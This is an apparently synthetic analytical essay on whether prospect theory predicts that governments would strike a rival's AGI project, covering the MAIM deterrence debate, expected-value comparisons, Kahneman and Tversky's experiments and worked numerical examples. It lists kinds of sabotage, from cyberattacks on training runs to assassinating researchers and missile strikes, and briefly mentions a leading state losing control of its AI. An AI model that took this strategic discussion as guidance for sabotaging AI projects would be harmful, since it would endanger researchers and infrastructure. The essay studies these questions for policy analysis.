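# Prospect theory and loss framing in decisions to strike a rival's AI project

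## Threats to strike a rival's AI project, and what expected value predicts

One of the central claims of prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under uncertainty, is that they gamble more readily to avoid a loss than to win a gain. Some strategists expect governments to threaten attacks on one another's most advanced AI projects. Leaders who see a rival's project as an impending loss of power may be more willing to carry out such a threat than expected value would predict. Testing this idea requires care because an expected-value calculation can also favour an attack.

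Suppose a government has warned a rival that it will attack if the rival keeps working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, or towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all of them. The rival has continued anyway, and the government's leaders must now strike or back down. Follow-through means carrying out the threat at that point. The threat's credibility is how likely the rival thinks follow-through is. The two can differ, because a rival may believe a bluff or dismiss a threat that the government intends to carry out.

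### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal to build a policy on such threats is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang published in 2025. They named the regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, later restated the reasoning for critics. A state that alone commanded superhuman AI scientists and engineers could field new weapons faster than any rival could counter them, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Strategists call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, because its holder can prevail over any rival. No promise of peaceful use would reassure the other states, and if the leading state lost control of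 its AI, they would suffer too. Either way, they have a reason to wreck the project first. Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors.

MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that commentators have sometimes confused the two. Someone can expect states to sabotage each other's projects and still think sabotage is a terrible idea. Only the forecast bears on whether leaders would follow through on their threats.

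Delaney, who takes China as the attacker and the United States as the leader in AI, lists six kinds of strike in ascending order of severity: cyberattacks on training runs and data centres; untraceable sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables; assassinations of leading researchers; conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid; tactical nuclear strikes; and a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere to burn out electronics across the continent. He expects the most severe kinds to be far less likely than the mildest. Conventional missile strikes are especially dangerous because the United States seems to have no way of knowing that an incoming warhead from China's long-range systems is conventional. A forecast that "China will strike" therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of strike. States already hack each other routinely, but no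 nuclear power has bombed another's computing industry.

MAIM also differs from MAD in what a state can gain by carrying out its threat. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, when retaliation can no longer save it. A MAIM strike comes before the feared event and might prevent it, so a government whose warning has failed still has something to gain by striking. Hendrycks and Khoja stress this difference in timing and add that the threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage.

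The same feature makes the threat weaker as a deterrent. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that a rival who halts its own programme loses essentially as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If losing the programme is the only penalty, continuing looks better than stopping unless a successful strike is certain, because stopping guarantees the loss.

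To deter a rival, then, the threat has to include further harm, and the rival has to believe it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the threatener must seem both able to do the damage and willing to accept the harm it would suffer in return. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on threats against targets beyond AI, which are more dangerous to carry out. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because it can push the rival towards less alarming methods of development or make it divert resources from research to protection.

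### Why a declining state might fight now

Mueller, a co-author of the RAND commentary, distinguishes preventive attacks from pre-emptive ones in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A pre-emptive attacker wants to strike before the other side does, while a preventive attacker expects to be worse off later and would rather fight sooner. A pre-emptive war may be legal, but a merely preventive one usually is not.

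Under this usage, a strike on a rival's AI project is preventive, because a training run is not an imminent attack. Hendrycks and Khoja nevertheless call MAIM "preemption", compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. Preemption has better legal standing than prevention, but the incentive they describe is still preventive.

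Political scientists have a standard account of that incentive. War destroys things, so two states should always be able to find a division of what they are disputing that both prefer to fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explained why they may fail to reach it. A state that is strong today but declining will accept a deal only if it gets at least as much as it could lock in by force. The rising state can promise that much, but once it has risen it can use its better position to break the promise, and it will want to if the shift in power is large and rapid enough. The declining state foresees this, so it fights while it is still strong.

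A hypothetical example shows why the size and speed of a shift in power matter. Two states divide 10 units of some good each year for ten years, 100 in all, and a war would destroy a fifth of whatever remains. If the declining state fights now, it can secure 60 per cent of the surviving 80 units, which is 48, and leave the rising state with 32. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 55 to 45. But if the declining state could secure only 10 per cent by force next year, it would get about 7 of the 72 units that survived, and the rising state would have no reason to concede more than that. Before the shift, the rising state can hand over at most this year's 10 units. The declining state would therefore get about 17 units by waiting, far fewer than 48, so it attacks. If its share would fall only to 55 per cent by next year, it could expect 10 units now and about 40 later, slightly more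 than war offers, and peace would hold.

Nobody in this example misjudges a probability, loses their temper or feels a loss more keenly than a gain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which looks for ways the United States could reassure its rivals, notes that bargaining can collapse like this even when both sides have complete information. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) calls the mechanism a leading rationalist explanation of war. An AI lead that widened over months, as the leader's own systems sped up its research, would be about as large and rapid a shift in power as one could imagine. So a strike on a rival's AI project would not, by itself, be evidence of a psychological bias.

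Leventoğlu and Slantchev also point out that the account does not specify how costly fighting solves the commitment problem. This gap is large in the case of AI, because a conquered rival can no longer break its promises, but one that has only lost a data centre can build another. A strike that delays a rival's project by six months leaves the attacker facing the same choice afterwards, against an angrier and probably better defended opponent.

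Powell describes a second mechanism that may fit better. A state may attack because it expects deterring a threat to cost more than trying to eliminate it. A government that expected to spend heavily for decades to stay safe beside an AGI-armed rival could reason this way even if it didn't fear conquest.

### The expected-value rule

Both mechanisms depend on comparing expected values. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The leaders should strike when the expected loss from striking is smaller than the expected loss from waiting.

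Let $D$ be the loss they would suffer if the rival gained a decisive advantage. Let $p$ be the probability of that if they wait, and $q$ the lower probability that remains after a strike. Let $C$ be the expected cost of the strike itself, including retaliation and the chance of a wider war. Waiting has an expected loss of $pD$ and striking one of $qD + C$, so the rule is to strike when

$$C < (p - q)\,D.$$

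The right-hand side is the part of the danger that the strike removes, so even a very dangerous rival does not justify a strike that would leave $q$ close to $p$.

This example applies the rule to made-up numbers. Suppose the rival's dominance would be a loss of 100 and a general war a loss of 120. If the leaders wait, the probability of dominance is 40 per cent. A missile strike halves that to 20 per cent, but it brings a loss of 5 from direct retaliation and a 10 per cent risk of war, which adds an expected loss of 12. A cyberattack lowers the probability only to 34 per cent, but it brings a direct loss of 1 and a 1 per cent risk of war, which adds an expected loss of 1.2. The last column of the table doubles the loss from dominance to 200 and keeps the other numbers the same.

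| Choice | Probability of rival's dominance | Expected cost of the strike | Expected loss if dominance costs 100 | Expected loss if dominance costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 40% | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Cyberattack | 34% | 2.2 | 36.2 | 70.2 |
| Missile strike | 20% | 17 | 37 | 57 |

The cyberattack is narrowly the best choice when the feared loss is 100, but the missile strike is best by a wide margin at 200. Under the expected-value rule, a larger feared loss strengthens the case for striking and also shifts the choice towards more violent kinds of strike. An outsider who saw leaders grow more frightened and move from hacking to bombing might well blame panic, even though the leaders had only calculated expected values. Evidence that frightened governments attack more often is therefore not evidence for prospect theory.

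Loss framing, which means seeing an outcome as a fall below a reference point, would have to explain something that this calculation does not. Suppose intelligence agencies lower their estimate of the probability of dominance to 30 per cent, a missile strike would still halve it, and no cyberattack is available. With the feared loss back at 100, the expected loss is now 30 from waiting and 32 from striking. Leaders who choose the smaller expected loss would hold back. If they strike anyway because holding back feels like accepting defeat, loss framing has changed their decision.

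Even that case is ambiguous, because these leaders have issued a threat and would lose some reputation by backing down. If they count that loss as 3, waiting comes to 33 and the rule favours the strike again. An observer who left reputation out of the calculation would wrongly attribute the strike to psychology, when expected value already predicts it.

### Would states follow through?

Published opinions differ widely on how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme and RAND's Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the low extreme. (Burdette also co-wrote *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.) Much of the disagreement is about the terms of the rule above.

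Analysts disagree about how large a loss a strike would prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja treat a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as a threat to a state's existence. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. He argues that a disarming first strike would be too complex to trust without real-world testing, and that the defender could respond with decoys, air-gapped systems and other means of delivery. If he is right, even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power, and the loss that would justify a strike is much smaller. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes a milder point, that a state that built AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and military power and might sometimes fail. But leaders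 will act on the loss they expect, and Mueller warns that their beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the facts do.

The laggard may also have better options than violence. Mueller suggests that China could let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the results and hope to put them to better use. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that stolen models could keep China competitive. A government that expects to catch up has a low $p$ and little reason to risk a war.

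MIRI mainly doubts how much a strike would achieve. Developers who notice interference with a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached, and AI hardware is spread over many sites and operators. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly, though MIRI calls this a limited sample. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument about delay, but neither side shows that a strike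 could permanently stop a determined great power.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM depends on seeing how far a rival has got, and that this is harder than its proponents acknowledge. Progress is also gradual, so a rival can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that visibility may be poor, but they draw the opposite lesson, that states unable to see well may strike early or by mistake. They write that "escalation is unavoidable" between rational states with no cooperative measures in place, a prediction that does not rely on loss framing.

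Mueller notes that interstate wars have been rare for eighty years despite plentiful hostility, and he thinks leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war. But he also cites Japan in 1941, whose strategic desperation led to a disastrous attack, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race would feel similarly desperate. MIRI also sees both possibilities. Risk-averse leaders might reject a gamble that expected value favours, while fear or ambition might lead others to accept dangers they would normally refuse.

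Delaney is unusual in putting numbers on his forecast. He breaks it into three steps:

1. China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives this about 70 per cent.
2. If so, China attacks, and delays American development by at least six months. About 60 per cent.
3. If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. About 60 per cent.

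The product, about 25 per cent, is his estimate of the probability that MAIM will slow AI development. Only the first two steps bear on whether China follows through, and together they give 42 per cent. That figure leaves out attacks that fail to cause six months' delay, so the probability that China tries something must be higher. It also combines hacking with missile strikes. One reader, replying under the essay, put the chance that China is worried enough to act at 90 per cent and, if it is, the chance of low-level sabotage at around 95 per cent and of direct strikes at around 20. That gives overall probabilities of roughly 86 per cent for sabotage and 18 per cent for direct strikes. Another reader thought even Delaney's 70 per cent was too high, and doubted that elderly party leaders would be confident enough in so outlandish a danger to start a war over it. These are individual judgements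 with no data behind them, and the spread between them is more informative than any single estimate.

In 2026 the debate has turned towards policy. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* looks at lowering the danger through mutual restraint, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, at lowering it through resilience. CNAS, by contrast, recommended in August that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The press took this as a call to consider bombing Chinese data centres (Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). The CNAS proposal reverses the usual roles, because the possible attacker is the country leading in AI. It also moves the choice of weapon into advance planning, which might reduce the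 influence of a political leader's state of mind on the day.

Delaney's second step treats psychology as a restraint on striking. He finds the strategic logic for attacking strong, but goes no higher than 60 per cent because leaders and institutions may find it hard to begin an attack. If prospect theory applies to these leaders, the fear of loss would instead make them more willing to strike.

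## How prospect theory describes choices under risk

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 as an alternative to expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice. Prospect theory predicts that people who fear a loss will gamble in some situations and accept a smaller, certain loss in others, and its formulas specify fairly exactly when they will do each.

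Expected utility theory resembles the expected-value rule, except that a person's utility need not rise in proportion to money. A second million is worth less to most people than the first, so someone can refuse a fair bet on a million and still be choosing consistently. Utility in this theory depends only on a person's final position. In prospect theory, people instead judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they do not weight them strictly by probability.

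### The 1979 lotteries

Kahneman and Tversky based *Prospect Theory* (1979) on short questions about imaginary money that they asked students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. Between 64 and 141 people answered each question. In the best-known pair, people chose between a sure 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, first as gains and then as losses. A typical Israeli household earned about 3,000 Israeli pounds a month at the time.

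| | Sure option | Gamble | Expected value of the gamble | What most people chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Win 3,000 | 80% chance of winning 4,000 | +3,200 | The sure gain (80%) |
| Losses | Lose 3,000 | 80% chance of losing 4,000 | −3,200 | The gamble (92%) |

Both majorities chose the option with the worse expected value. With gains, they gave up an expected 200 to be certain of winning. With losses, they accepted an extra 200 of expected loss to keep a one-in-five chance of losing nothing. Ordinary risk aversion explains the first choice but not the second, where a risk-averse person would have taken the certain loss.

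Another pair of questions shows why the reference point matters. In the first, people imagine receiving 1,000 and then choose between gaining another 500 for certain and an even chance of gaining another 1,000. In the second, they imagine receiving 2,000 and then choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In both, the safe option leaves them with 1,500 and the gamble leaves them with 1,000 or 2,000. Most people took the safe option in the first question and the gamble in the second, whereas people who cared only about the final amount would answer both the same way.

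### The value function

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the theory its standard mathematical form. They recruited 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and lists of sure amounts. The point at which a student switched from one to the other showed which sure amount seemed as good, or as bad, as the gamble. To these answers they fitted a value function, in which $x$ is a gain or loss in dollars:

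$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses. An exponent below one makes each further dollar count slightly less than the one before, so losing 200 dollars is about 1.84 times as bad as losing 100. The median $\lambda$, the coefficient of loss aversion, was 2.25, so a loss counts for 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. On a graph the function is S-shaped, with a kink at the reference point, where it becomes steeper for losses.

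These formulas do not specify the reference point. In an experiment, the wording of the question usually fixes it, but outside the laboratory it is much harder to identify. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, thought that a person's view of a decision depends partly on how the problem is formulated and partly on the person's norms, habits and character. Eleven years later they still acknowledged that "no formal theory of framing is available". Anyone who applies prospect theory to a historical decision therefore needs separate evidence of the reference point. Otherwise they can infer from a reckless decision that the leader must have been facing a loss, and then count the same decision as a success for the theory.

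### Probability weighting

The other formula converts a stated probability $p$ into a decision weight. For gains it is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

and for losses it is the same with $\delta$ in place of $\gamma$. The median values were 0.61 for $\gamma$ and 0.69 for $\delta$, which give these weights:

| Stated probability | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
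|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a gain | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Weight on a loss | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

A decision weight measures how much a probability affects a choice, not how likely the person believes the outcome is. Someone can know that the probability of a loss is 80 per cent and still choose as though it were only 67 per cent.

Together the two formulas reproduce the 1979 answers. The sure gain of 3,000 has a value of about 1,150 and the gamble about 900, so people take the sure gain. With losses, the sure option has a value of about −2,580 and the gamble about −2,230, so they gamble. These choices depend mostly on the probability weights and very little on the curve of the value function. With true probabilities in place of the weights, the gamble over losses would have a value of about −2,660, slightly worse than the sure loss,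 and people would accept the sure loss. They gamble mainly because they give an 80 per cent chance of a loss much less than four-fifths of the weight they give a certain loss.

Certainty has the same effect in choices about lives. Most respondents in the 1981 study preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 100 lives to a certain loss of 75, although the gamble's expected loss is 80 lives. When both probabilities were divided by ten, most instead preferred a 10 per cent chance of losing 75 lives to an 8 per cent chance of losing 100.

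In a further version, respondents learned that lives were at risk only if a particular virus carried the disease, and that there was a 10 per cent chance that it did. In that case, one programme meant a sure loss of 75 lives and the other an 80 per cent chance of losing 100. The overall chances were again 10 and 8 per cent, yet people chose as they had when the loss was certain. Apparently they ignored the 90 per cent chance that nobody would die. Tversky and Kahneman called this the pseudocertainty effect: people can treat a loss as certain merely because they are thinking about the scenario in which it happens.

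The original theory weighted each outcome separately, which could make an option look better than another that was at least as good in every respect. The 1992 version fixes this by ranking a gamble's possible losses from worst to mildest. The worst loss gets the weight for its own probability. The next worst gets the weight for the two probabilities combined, minus the weight given to the worst loss.

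Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of losing 200 dollars and a 20 per cent chance of losing 100. The larger loss gets a weight of 0.17. The smaller loss gets 0.16, which is the weight for a 30 per cent chance of losing at least 100 dollars (0.33) minus the 0.17 for the larger loss. The two weights are about equal, although the smaller loss is twice as likely. A small chance of the worst outcome therefore has a disproportionate influence and makes people more cautious.

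### The fourfold pattern

Because people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, the theory predicts four attitudes to risk. The table shows the median sure amount, in dollars, that the students in the 1992 experiment treated as equivalent to each gamble.

| Gamble | Expected value | Equivalent sure amount | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning 100 | +5 | +14 | Gambles on an unlikely gain |
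| 95% chance of winning 100 | +95 | +78 | Settles for less than a likely gain |
| 5% chance of losing 100 | −5 | −8 | Pays extra to avoid an unlikely loss |
| 95% chance of losing 100 | −95 | −84 | Gambles to escape a likely loss |

Prospect theory predicts that people tend to gamble on unlikely gains and to avoid likely losses, but are cautious when gains are likely or losses unlikely. The same person can therefore buy lottery tickets and home insurance. In an experiment with 25 students, 22 showed all four attitudes. When the chance of a loss was 50 per cent or more, all 25 mostly gambled, and 87 per cent of their choices were risk-seeking. When it was 10 per cent or less, 80 per cent of their choices were cautious.

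With the median parameters, prospect theory predicts that people switch from insuring to gambling when the probability of loss reaches about 25 per cent, if the alternative is a sure loss equal to the gamble's expected loss. The students' answers agree with this, since they treated a 25 per cent chance of losing 100 dollars as equivalent to a sure loss of 23.50 dollars, very close to the expected loss of 25 dollars. So people start to gamble well before a loss is nearly certain, but they tend not to when the loss is remote.

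The students Tversky and Kahneman questioned would have paid 14 dollars to be rid of a 1 per cent chance of losing 400, three and a half times the expected loss. Tversky and Kahneman expected this caution about unlikely losses only where "the outcomes are not extreme", and 400 dollars was the largest loss in their questions. They also warned that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it completely. A leader facing a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war might overweight it, as the students did, or ignore it, and the theory does not predict which.

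### Loss aversion, risk-seeking in losses and framing

*Applications of Prospect Theory to Political Science* (Levy 2003) lists people's tendency to overweight losses separately from their willingness to take risks when facing losses. These two tendencies can lead the same person toward opposite choices, but writing on foreign policy often uses "loss aversion" for everything prospect theory predicts about losses.

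The coefficient of 2.25 represents loss aversion, which makes people cautious when a choice could leave them either above or below the reference point. The median student would accept a coin flip that risked a loss of 100 dollars only if the possible win was at least 202 dollars.

Risk-seeking in losses is a preference for a gamble over a sure loss of equal or better expected value. It comes from the decision weights and the curve of the value function, not from loss aversion. When every outcome is either a loss or zero, the loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies every term on both sides and cancels out. A person who weighs losses and gains equally will therefore gamble on losses as readily as someone who weighs losses five times as heavily as gains.

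Whether someone takes an even bet of 100 dollars can depend on the starting point they use to count gains and losses. If they count from the money they have now, the possible gain has a value of 57.5 and the possible loss a value of −129.5. With the decision weights, the bet comes to about −35, so they refuse it. If they lost 100 dollars an hour ago and still count from what they had before, refusing the bet means accepting that loss, at −129.5. Taking it means an even chance of being 200 dollars down or back where they started, which comes to −108, so they take the bet even though the odds and the money are the same.

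They will also accept quite bad odds to avoid a sure loss. On the 1992 estimates, a sure loss of 100 dollars is as unattractive as a 64 per cent chance of losing 200. That gamble has an expected loss of 128 dollars, so a person would tolerate an expected loss about a quarter larger than the sure one. But if the chance of losing 200 dollars were 70 per cent, the same person would accept the sure loss.

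A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused only by how the options are described. In the classic demonstration, the disease problem of 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent of the students chose to save 200 for certain.

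Another 155 students read the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time 78 per cent chose the gamble. The usual explanation is that readers of the first version count from 600 deaths and see each survivor as a gain, while readers of the second count from no deaths and see each death as a loss. The researchers saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

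The disease problem shows that wording can shift the reference point of people who have just read about an imaginary problem and have no stake in it. It is weaker evidence that an adviser could do the same to someone who has thought about a real problem for months. Risk-seeking in losses also doesn't require special wording, since a leader who would see a situation as a loss under every description is still in the domain of losses.

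Another of the 1981 experiments suggests that adding up the outcomes of separate choices can reduce these errors. A group of 150 students faced two decisions at once. Most took a sure gain of 240 dollars over a 25 per cent chance of winning 1,000, and most took a 75 per cent chance of losing 1,000 over a sure loss of 750. Together, those choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning 240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing 760. The two rejected options together give a 25 per cent chance of winning 250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing 750, which is 10 dollars better whatever happens. Seventy-three per cent chose the worse combination and 3 per cent the better one. When the researchers showed the combined totals to 86 other people, all chose the better one.

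### How well the findings have held up

The 1979 results have held up well when other researchers repeated the experiments. In 2019 an international team put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, after adjusting the sums to local incomes. The results replicated for 94 per cent of the questions, although 77 per cent of the effects were smaller than in the original study. About a third of the participants had already heard of loss aversion, but this made little difference to their answers.

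The least reliable finding was the reversal of preferences between gains and losses, on which risk-seeking in losses depends. It appeared in 73 per cent of the tests across countries and questions, while the other effects, including framing, appeared in all 19 countries. At first sight, this weakens the case for expecting threatened leaders to gamble.

The failures, however, came from questions that did not offer a choice between a sure loss and a probable larger one. One question offered a 20 per cent chance of losing 4,000 or a 25 per cent chance of losing 3,000. People split almost evenly, whether the sums were losses or gains, so there was no preference to reverse. The other weak results involved chances of 0.1 or 0.2 per cent. The contrast between a sure 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 replicated in every country. The evidence is therefore good for likely losses but mixed for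 very unlikely ones.

Prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of the participants' paired answers, and only prospect theory could explain 47 per cent of them. The second figure is more informative, because any pair that fits expected utility also fits some version of prospect theory. All the money was imaginary, and the participants were young and well educated, with a median age of 29.

### The dispute over loss aversion

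Researchers disagree much more about loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates of $\lambda$ from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The mean was 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This evidence suggests that the original estimate of 2.25 was a little high, but that losses count for about twice as much as gains.

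Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, put loss aversion at only 1.31. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, note that the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval was 1.1, barely above the value of 1 that represents equal treatment of gains and losses, and that only 6 of the 19 studies in the analysis found significant loss aversion. They attribute the gap between this meta-analysis and the one by Brown and colleagues to differences in the literatures, tasks and versions of the model used. Brown and colleagues covered far more research but had looser criteria for including it.

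Zeif and Yechiam argue that the usual method of measuring loss aversion is biased. If so, collecting more estimates doesn't help. Researchers often offer a fixed possible win, say 100 dollars, against a rising series of possible losses, most of them smaller than the win. A participant who rejects even the small losses gets a very high $\lambda$, but the list can't produce an equally extreme score in the other direction. They calculate that someone answering one such list at random would appear to weigh losses about three and a half times as heavily as gains.

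They tested this by changing the list. With the usual list, only 22.8 per cent of 400 participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing 6 euros. A second study kept the possible win around 6 dollars but varied the possible loss from 4 to 8 dollars, in random order. In that study, 50.7 per cent accepted the even bet, as one would expect if gains and losses counted equally. Loss aversion returned at higher stakes, with an average $\lambda$ of 1.16 for losses of about 40 dollars and 1.54 for amounts such as 100 dollars.

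Other critics also think loss aversion depends on circumstances. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, reviewed their work and concluded that it depends on which option is the status quo and whether the stakes are large enough to matter. The range of gains and losses people see in an experiment also affects it. If higher stakes bring out loss aversion, grave decisions should show more of it than small bets do. But nobody can safely extrapolate from 100-dollar bets to decisions that could determine a country's fate.

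Recent work has not settled whether loss aversion depends on how people learn the odds. Some researchers had found that it shrinks or disappears when people learn the odds from repeated experience rather than a written description. Busch and Pachur (2024), in *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion*, re-analysed the available data and found that people in most of the datasets overweighted losses in both settings, with no credible difference. But few of the studies had used gambles that mix gains with losses, which are needed to measure loss aversion properly.

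Age might matter too, since heads of government are usually much older than students. In *A Meta-analysis of Age-related effect on Loss Aversion* (2025), Gupta and Mukherjee pooled seven studies and found a small effect of age. But when they treated age as a continuous variable, the relationship was tiny and in the opposite direction, and they found no significant difference between age groups.

This dispute does not matter if a leader believes that every available option leaves the country worse off than the reference point, because $\lambda$ then cancels out and the choice is the same whether the true figure is 1.3 or 2. It matters when one option could also bring a gain. A high $\lambda$ then favors restraint, because the leader would give extra weight to the gamble's possible losses.

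### High stakes and individual people

Experiments with large sums have mostly tested gains. Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments in which master's students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at those stakes, the students valued a 5 per cent chance of a prize at about three times its expected value, so carelessness about trivial amounts does not fully explain why people overweight small probabilities. But the students showed little of the usual caution about likely gains, and they could not lose anything. Researchers cannot easily impose large losses on volunteers, so the closest evidence on such losses comes from studies that use hypothetical questions, including one of experienced oil executives that found the same fourfold pattern.

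Even where the pattern is strong, it describes groups better than individuals. In the 1992 experiment, students who faced the same gamble again on another day gave answers that correlated at only 0.55 with their earlier ones. A student's caution about likely gains barely predicted how that student would treat likely losses, so the students did not divide into bold and timid types. In a later replication that tested for nine departures from expected utility, no participant showed all nine.

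The formulas also assume stated probabilities, which people rarely have outside experiments. When people must judge the odds themselves, the weights they give them depend on the source of the uncertainty. Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people prefer betting on events in their own field of expertise to betting on a chance device with matching odds, even though the odds in their field are vaguer. An experienced commander might therefore find a military gamble more attractive than a lottery with the same chance of success.

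## A decision to strike, worked through in numbers

Once the outcomes of a strike have numbers, prospect theory's formulas predict whether a leader will order it. Suppose the present balance of power is 0, a world in which the rival has built AGI and dominates is −100, and a failed strike, after which the rival retaliates and still dominates, is −200. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter, because multiplying every outcome by ten doesn't change the predicted choice.

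If the state waits, the rival is certain to succeed, an outcome worth −100 to the state. If it strikes, it has an even chance of ending at 0 or −200. Both options have an expected value of −100, so expected value gives no reason to prefer either.

### One strike, two reference points

The arithmetic is the same as for the even bet of 100 dollars, with a country's position in place of the money. A leader who measures gains and losses from the present balance of power is like the gambler who has just lost 100 dollars. On the 1992 estimates, waiting has a value of −129.5 and striking has a value of −108.2, so this leader strikes.

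A leader who has already accepted the rival's dominance measures gains and losses from −100. Waiting is then worth 0, and striking has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing another 100. That gamble is worth about −35, so this leader waits.

A leader whose reference point is 0 would strike even if the chance of failure were as high as 64 per cent, while one whose reference point is −100 would strike only if it were below about 21 per cent. A leader who maximised expected value would strike if it were below 50 per cent. Two governments with the same weapons and intelligence could therefore make opposite decisions when the chance of failure is between about 21 and 64 per cent, and an outsider who didn't know their reference points could not tell which would attack.

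### Why loss aversion cancels out

It is tempting to explain the first leader's strike by saying that losses hurt about twice as much as gains please. The algebra rules this out. Let $S$ be the sure loss from waiting, $L$ the loss if the strike fails, and $p$ the chance of failure, with success restoring the reference point. The leader strikes when

$$-\lambda\,w(p)\,L^{0.88} > -\lambda\,S^{0.88}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad w(p) < \left(\frac{S}{L}\right)^{0.88}.$$

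The loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ is on both sides, so its size makes no difference.

The coefficient does matter to the leader whose reference point is −100, because for that leader a successful strike is a gain. The highest acceptable chance of failure is 21 per cent when $\lambda$ is 2.25, 25 per cent at the 1.955 that Brown and colleagues found, and 37 per cent at the 1.31 that Walasek and colleagues estimated. Greater loss aversion therefore makes this leader less willing to strike, so anyone who argues that leaders will attack because they are loss-averse is relying on the wrong part of the theory.

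### How bad failure can be

The inequality also gives the highest chance of failure that a leader who measures gains and losses from 0 would accept to avoid a sure loss of 100. The last column of the table shows the largest expected loss the leader would accept, which is that chance multiplied by the loss from failure.

| Loss if the strike fails | Highest chance of failure under expected value | Highest chance under prospect theory | Largest expected loss accepted |
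|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 64% | 128 |
| 300 | 33% | 38% | 115 |
| 400 | 25% | 25% | 101 |
| 500 | 20% | 18% | 91 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 6.6% | 66 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.3% | 29 |

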